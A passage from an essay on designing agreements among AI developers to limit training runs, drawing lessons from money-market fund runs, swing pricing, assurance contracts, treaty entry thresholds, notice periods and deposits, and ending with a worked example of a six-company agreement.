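It is also unclear where the line is. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance may look like a normal training run, or like researchers quietly finding a better method. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) makes a version of this objection. A state that misreads its rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Defenders of MAIM can reply that some vagueness helps, because a state that doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it. Vagueness helps less if the state thinks its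 rival has already crossed the line.

Threats of sabotage also give states a reason to hide their data centres, which would make undeclared compute harder to find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that states will instead accept inspections to show their rivals that there is nothing worth attacking. To agree to this, a state would have to believe that opening its data centres would make an attack less likely and that the inspectors weren't choosing targets.

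## Rules for joining and leaving an agreement

Even a promise backed by money can collapse if its terms reward the first member to leave. American regulators made this mistake when they tried to prevent another run on money market funds like the one that followed Lehman's bankruptcy in 2008.

### A limit on withdrawals that sped them up

From October 2016, American funds that lent to companies and banks could charge investors up to 2% to withdraw, or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, once *weekly liquid assets*, the holdings that would turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of the total. The SEC hoped this would give panicking investors time to cool off, but Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to get out before a fund could stop them. Similarly, in a model of a fund by Cipriani, Martin and colleagues (2014), some investors who would otherwise wait for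 more news withdraw at once if the fund might lock them in.

In two weeks of March 2020, as the pandemic spread, institutional investors withdrew $96 billion from these funds, about 30% of their holdings. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, compared each fund's daily withdrawals with its weekly liquid assets two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see. In the calm month before the run, the level of liquid assets made no difference to withdrawals. During the run, a fund whose liquid assets were 6.5 percentage points lower lost about an extra 0.9% of its money each day, roughly a third of the average daily loss. The effect was about a third stronger for funds with liquid assets below 40% than for those above 50%.

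Investors don't seem to have simply been leaving the funds that were shortest of cash. Withdrawals bore no relation to the share of assets that a fund could turn into cash within a day, which had no bearing on the restrictions but should have mattered more to investors worried about cash. Li and colleagues also found that in the 2008 run, which was about as large, withdrawals didn't speed up as funds neared 30%. That comparison is less conclusive because funds in 2008 didn't have to publish the figure every day, and daily publication may have caused some of the damage in 2020.

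No fund imposed a fee or stopped withdrawals. The SEC found that the 30% line also made managers hold on to liquid assets that were meant for paying investors. In 2023, it abolished the power to stop withdrawals temporarily. Some fund companies wanted to keep the power without the line, but the SEC thought the possibility of a stop would still frighten investors.

An AI pledge that lapses when two of its six members have left has the same kind of threshold. After the first departure, each remaining company can see that one more will end the pledge, which gives it a reason to leave before the others. Like the fund managers, members might also avoid recording a breach because doing so would bring the pledge closer to lapsing. Anthropic's commitments that depend on its rivals' behaviour carry some of this risk, although nobody knows exactly where their thresholds are.

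### Making leavers pay, or making them wait

Investors rush to leave a fund partly because those who stay pay for the departures. Suppose 100 investors each have £1 in a fund that loses 5% on anything it sells in a hurry. If 20 of them leave with £1 each, the fund has to sell about £21 of assets, and everyone who stays loses 1.3p. If 80 leave, each of the other 20 loses 21p. *Swing pricing* reduces what leavers receive, to cover the cost of selling. In this example, leavers get 95p each, and those who stay still have £1 each however many leave. In the earlier formula, this raises *t*, the cost of leaving, and removes the penalty for being last.

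Jin, Kacperczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Swing Pricing and Fragility in Open-End Mutual Funds*, found that swing pricing greatly reduced withdrawals from British corporate bond funds when markets were under stress. In their 2020 draft, the average fund with ordinary pricing lost £8.86 million a month in such periods, compared with £0.2 million for the average fund with swing pricing or a similar method. They also followed individual investors in the draft and found that the same investor was less likely to withdraw in a crisis after a fund had switched to one of these methods.

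Lewrick and Schanz (2023) were less favourable in *Towards a Macroprudential Framework for Investment Funds*, finding that swing pricing reduced withdrawals in normal conditions but failed to contain them under stress. The earlier *Is the price right?* compared funds in Luxembourg, where swing pricing was legal, with American funds and suggested that managers may not have charged departing investors enough in a crisis. The British evidence is stronger because it shows which funds used swing pricing, whereas the Luxembourg group included some that didn't. But both results make sense if an exit charge works only when it is about as large as the harm a departure causes.

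Exit charges also discourage joining. The SEC's 2023 reform required institutional funds of this kind to charge departing investors when a day's net withdrawals exceeded 5% of assets, unless the cost was trivial. Between June 2023 and October 2024, the number of these funds fell from 35 to 14 and their assets from $631 billion to $322 billion, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Sold Under False Pretenses*. The institute represents fund companies and opposed the charge, but the Office of Financial Research's *OFR Monitor Shows U.S. Money Market Fund Asset Growth* (2024) also reports that funds closed or converted ahead of the rule. Regulators may not have minded, since most of the money that left went into funds holding government debt, but an AI company deterred by an exit charge would stay outside the agreement and keep training.

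A bank can also refuse to pay. If the bank in Diamond's example stops paying after 25 withdrawals, waiting pays 1.81 however many people are queuing. Depositors who don't need their money early then have no reason to queue, so the bank never has to refuse anyone.

It is hard to get depositors to believe the threat of a freeze. Ennis and Keister (2007), in *Bank Runs and Institutions*, point out that once a run has begun, a well-meaning government won't want to freeze every account, because some people urgently need their money. If depositors expect the freeze to come only after 60 people have been paid, those who wait will get 1.16, less than the 1.28 paid at the counter, so running makes sense again. In *Commitment and Equilibrium Bank Runs* (Ennis and Keister, 2007), a firm commitment to stop payments rules out runs, but a partial stop may not.

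The money funds' restriction was much weaker than Diamond's. It became available only after a fund had used up much of its cash, and each fund's board could decide whether to use it. It also threatened people who might need their money within days.

### Pledges that bind nobody until enough join

A *conditional pledge* takes effect only once enough others have made and kept the same one. A company can therefore sign first without having to slow down alone.

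Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, took this idea a step further. In an ordinary assurance contract, people promise money for a shared project and get it back if too few others join. Tabarrok added a bonus for those who joined if the project fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) explains it with a project worth $100 to each of ten people, who would each have to pay $80. If the project needs all ten and the bonus is, say, $5, each person's gain is:

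| | The other nine join | At least one doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | $0 | $0 |
| Join, ordinary contract | $20 | $0 |
| Join, contract with bonus | $20 | $5 |

Under the ordinary contract, someone who expects the agreement to fail loses nothing by joining but has no reason to join. If joiners receive a bonus when the agreement fails, joining is better whatever the others do. In laboratory experiments reported in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found that paying the bonus only to people who joined early nearly doubled the rate of success. In theory nobody has to pay the bonus, but in practice it came due about a third of the time, according to the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*. For an AI agreement, a government or charity would probably have to fund the bonus.

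A conditional pledge to pause resembles crowdfunding only until enough companies have joined for it to take effect. A crowdfunding backer pays once, but a company has to keep to the pause every day. The pledge protects a company that joins early, but once it takes effect, a company could still gain by cheating while the others comply. Such a company might even sign eagerly to get its rivals to stop.

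Treaties have long used thresholds for taking effect, and the wording of the threshold matters. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least eleven members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. It took effect on schedule in January 1989, and every country eventually joined. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 states on a list. It has not taken effect because nine of them have not ratified it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

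The Montreal Protocol's threshold was a share of consumption, so no small country could hold it up, whereas any one of the 44 states can block the test ban. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, there would be only about a 10% chance that all 44 would ratify. The thresholds don't fully explain the different outcomes, since chemical companies were developing substitutes for their products, while nuclear states had no alternative to nuclear weapons. The test ban has also had some effect without entering into force. Its monitoring stations operate, and in the quarter-century after 1998 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon.

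A threshold below full membership also has a drawback. If an AI pledge needs only five of six companies, each would like to be the one that stays out, so that it can continue at full speed while the others hold back.

### Notice, limited punishments and small steps

A notice period reduces the head start that a company gets by leaving first. In the earlier example, a company had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would keep the pledge, because it got 0 if it stayed and the rival left. If the rival has to announce its departure and both restart on the same day, both companies get 2. Staying is then worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rival stays. This is more than the 2 from leaving for any *p* above zero, so the gain from leaving first disappears, at least for companies that leave openly.

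Notice also gives members time to negotiate. In March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. It then held talks with the United States and suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it had to wait only that one remaining day. An AI agreement should therefore require a full new notice period from any member that takes back its notice and later decides to leave, and should keep inspectors in place until the period ends.

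Limited punishments address a different fear, that one violation will bring down the whole agreement. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had managed successfully for generations. First offenders usually received a small penalty, and repeat offenders received larger ones. The small penalty was enough to show others that people were watching, and it didn't drive out someone who had made a mistake or had a bad year.

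Leniency is particularly valuable when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose that each month they have a 2% chance of wrongly reporting each of six honest companies. The agreement has about a 23% chance of lasting a year if one report ends it, and about an 87% chance if it takes two reports against the same company. But one secret training run might give an AI company a decisive lead, which a farmer can't get by taking too much shared water one night. Leniency is therefore better suited to minor violations, such as late paperwork, than to serious ones, such as hidden data centres.

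Small reciprocal steps reduce what a party can gain by cheating. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States ease the Cold War by announcing a modest concession, carrying it out, and inviting the Soviet Union to respond. In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others didn't, and the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests that August. The political scientist Andrew Kydd later worked out that a convincing step has to give up enough that a party planning to cheat wouldn't take it, but little enough that an honest party could bear being wrong about the other side. By this standard, Anthropic's 14-day wait is small enough for an honest party to risk but not very convincing.

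Suppose a company would get 5 from a year in which it alone cheats, 4 from a year in which everyone keeps the pledge, and 2 from a year of racing. It would break a single year-long pledge. If the companies instead renew the pledge every month and notice any cheating within the month, a company that cheats in the first month gets one month at the rate of 5 and eleven at the rate of 2, an average of 2.25. Keeping the pledge is much better, except in the last month, when no later months remain in which cheating could lead to racing. Rivals that foresee this will cheat in the month before, and so on back to the start. The companies are therefore safer if they keep renewing the pledge without a fixed final date.

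### An agreement among six developers

The following agreement combines these terms. The numbers are invented, and we assume that governments have given the companies permission to coordinate.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Limit | No member may carry out a training run above an agreed size. Members renew the limit every three months, with no final date. |
| Entry | The agreement binds nobody until five of the six have signed, paid a deposit and admitted inspectors. |
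| Leaving | A member must give 90 days' notice. The limit and inspections still apply to it, and any other member may give notice and restart on the same day. |
| Deposit | Each member gives an outside trustee $4 billion in government debt. A hidden run above the limit forfeits all of it, and a late report forfeits 1%. |
| First violation | The violator shelves the model. The others stay in the agreement but may each do as much extra training as the violator did. |
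| Disputes | An independent panel rules within 30 days. Nobody's duties change until it does. |

Suppose each point in the earlier payoffs is worth $1 billion and the panel has an even chance of proving a hidden run. A $4 billion deposit would then make cheating cost $2 billion on average. Like the fine in the earlier example, that is just enough to deter a company that could make $5 billion by being the only one to cheat. The trustee has to collect the money even if the agreement has since fallen apart, or the deposit would stop deterring cheating just when members lose confidence.

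Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that one of the six members has a secret training run. Under a bare pledge, each of the other five would have to guess how the rest will react. Under this agreement, the panel rules in 30 days and nobody can leave openly in less than 90, so a member loses nothing by waiting for the ruling.

The agreement holds if the panel can clear the accused company convincingly. Suppose that, after the report, the other members think there is a 40% chance that the company cheated. If the panel would find a real run 80% of the time, a ruling that clears the company lowers their estimate to about 12%. If the panel would find one only 30% of the time, because the alleged run is in an undeclared data centre, their estimate stays at about 32%. The deposit may still keep members in the agreement, but its effect also depends on the panel's ability to find cheating. If the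 chance of proof falls from 50% to 25%, a company that could make $5 billion by cheating would stay honest only if it were certain that all the others would too.

Paying forfeited money to the remaining members would compensate them, as swing pricing does, but would also give them a reason to make accusations. Spending it on safety research would be safer.

**A real breach.** An employee reveals that one company has trained above the limit for two months, and the panel confirms it. The company loses its $4 billion and shelves the model. The others can each do two months of extra training, so none of them has to leave to catch up. If all five use the extra time, the world gets five models that are more powerful than the limit was meant to allow, but the limit still applies to the next run.

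The deposit won't deter cheating if the expected gain is large enough. If a company expected to gain $20 billion from cheating, the deposit would have to be at least $32 billion, and no sum a company could plausibly deposit would deter it if it thought one run would let it dominate the industry. Shelving the model also doesn't undo the research that the model has already sped up. The company might refuse to shelve the model, and then the panel would need a court or a regulator to make it comply.

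A notice period protects members from each other, but it also slows their response to developers outside the agreement. Suppose the members have stopped training and are six months ahead of a developer that won't join. The rival gains three months on them during the notice period, so to avoid falling behind, they have to give notice while they are still three months ahead. If they wait until the lead is one month, the rival will be two months ahead when they restart.

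The members could agree in advance to raise the limit a little for everyone each time the lead shrinks by a month. This avoids the money funds' mistake, because no single threshold prompts a rush to leave and members gain nothing by leaving before the limit rises. But the agreement will slow its members less as the rival catches up, and they will be tempted to exaggerate the rival's progress.

The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive by restricting members' trade with outsiders in the chemicals it controlled. The equivalent for AI would be to deny the rival advanced chips or access to customers. Six companies that tried this on their own might well be breaking competition law, and they couldn't stop a foreign government from supplying the chips. The agreement holds against a fast outsider only if the governments that control the chips and the markets take part.
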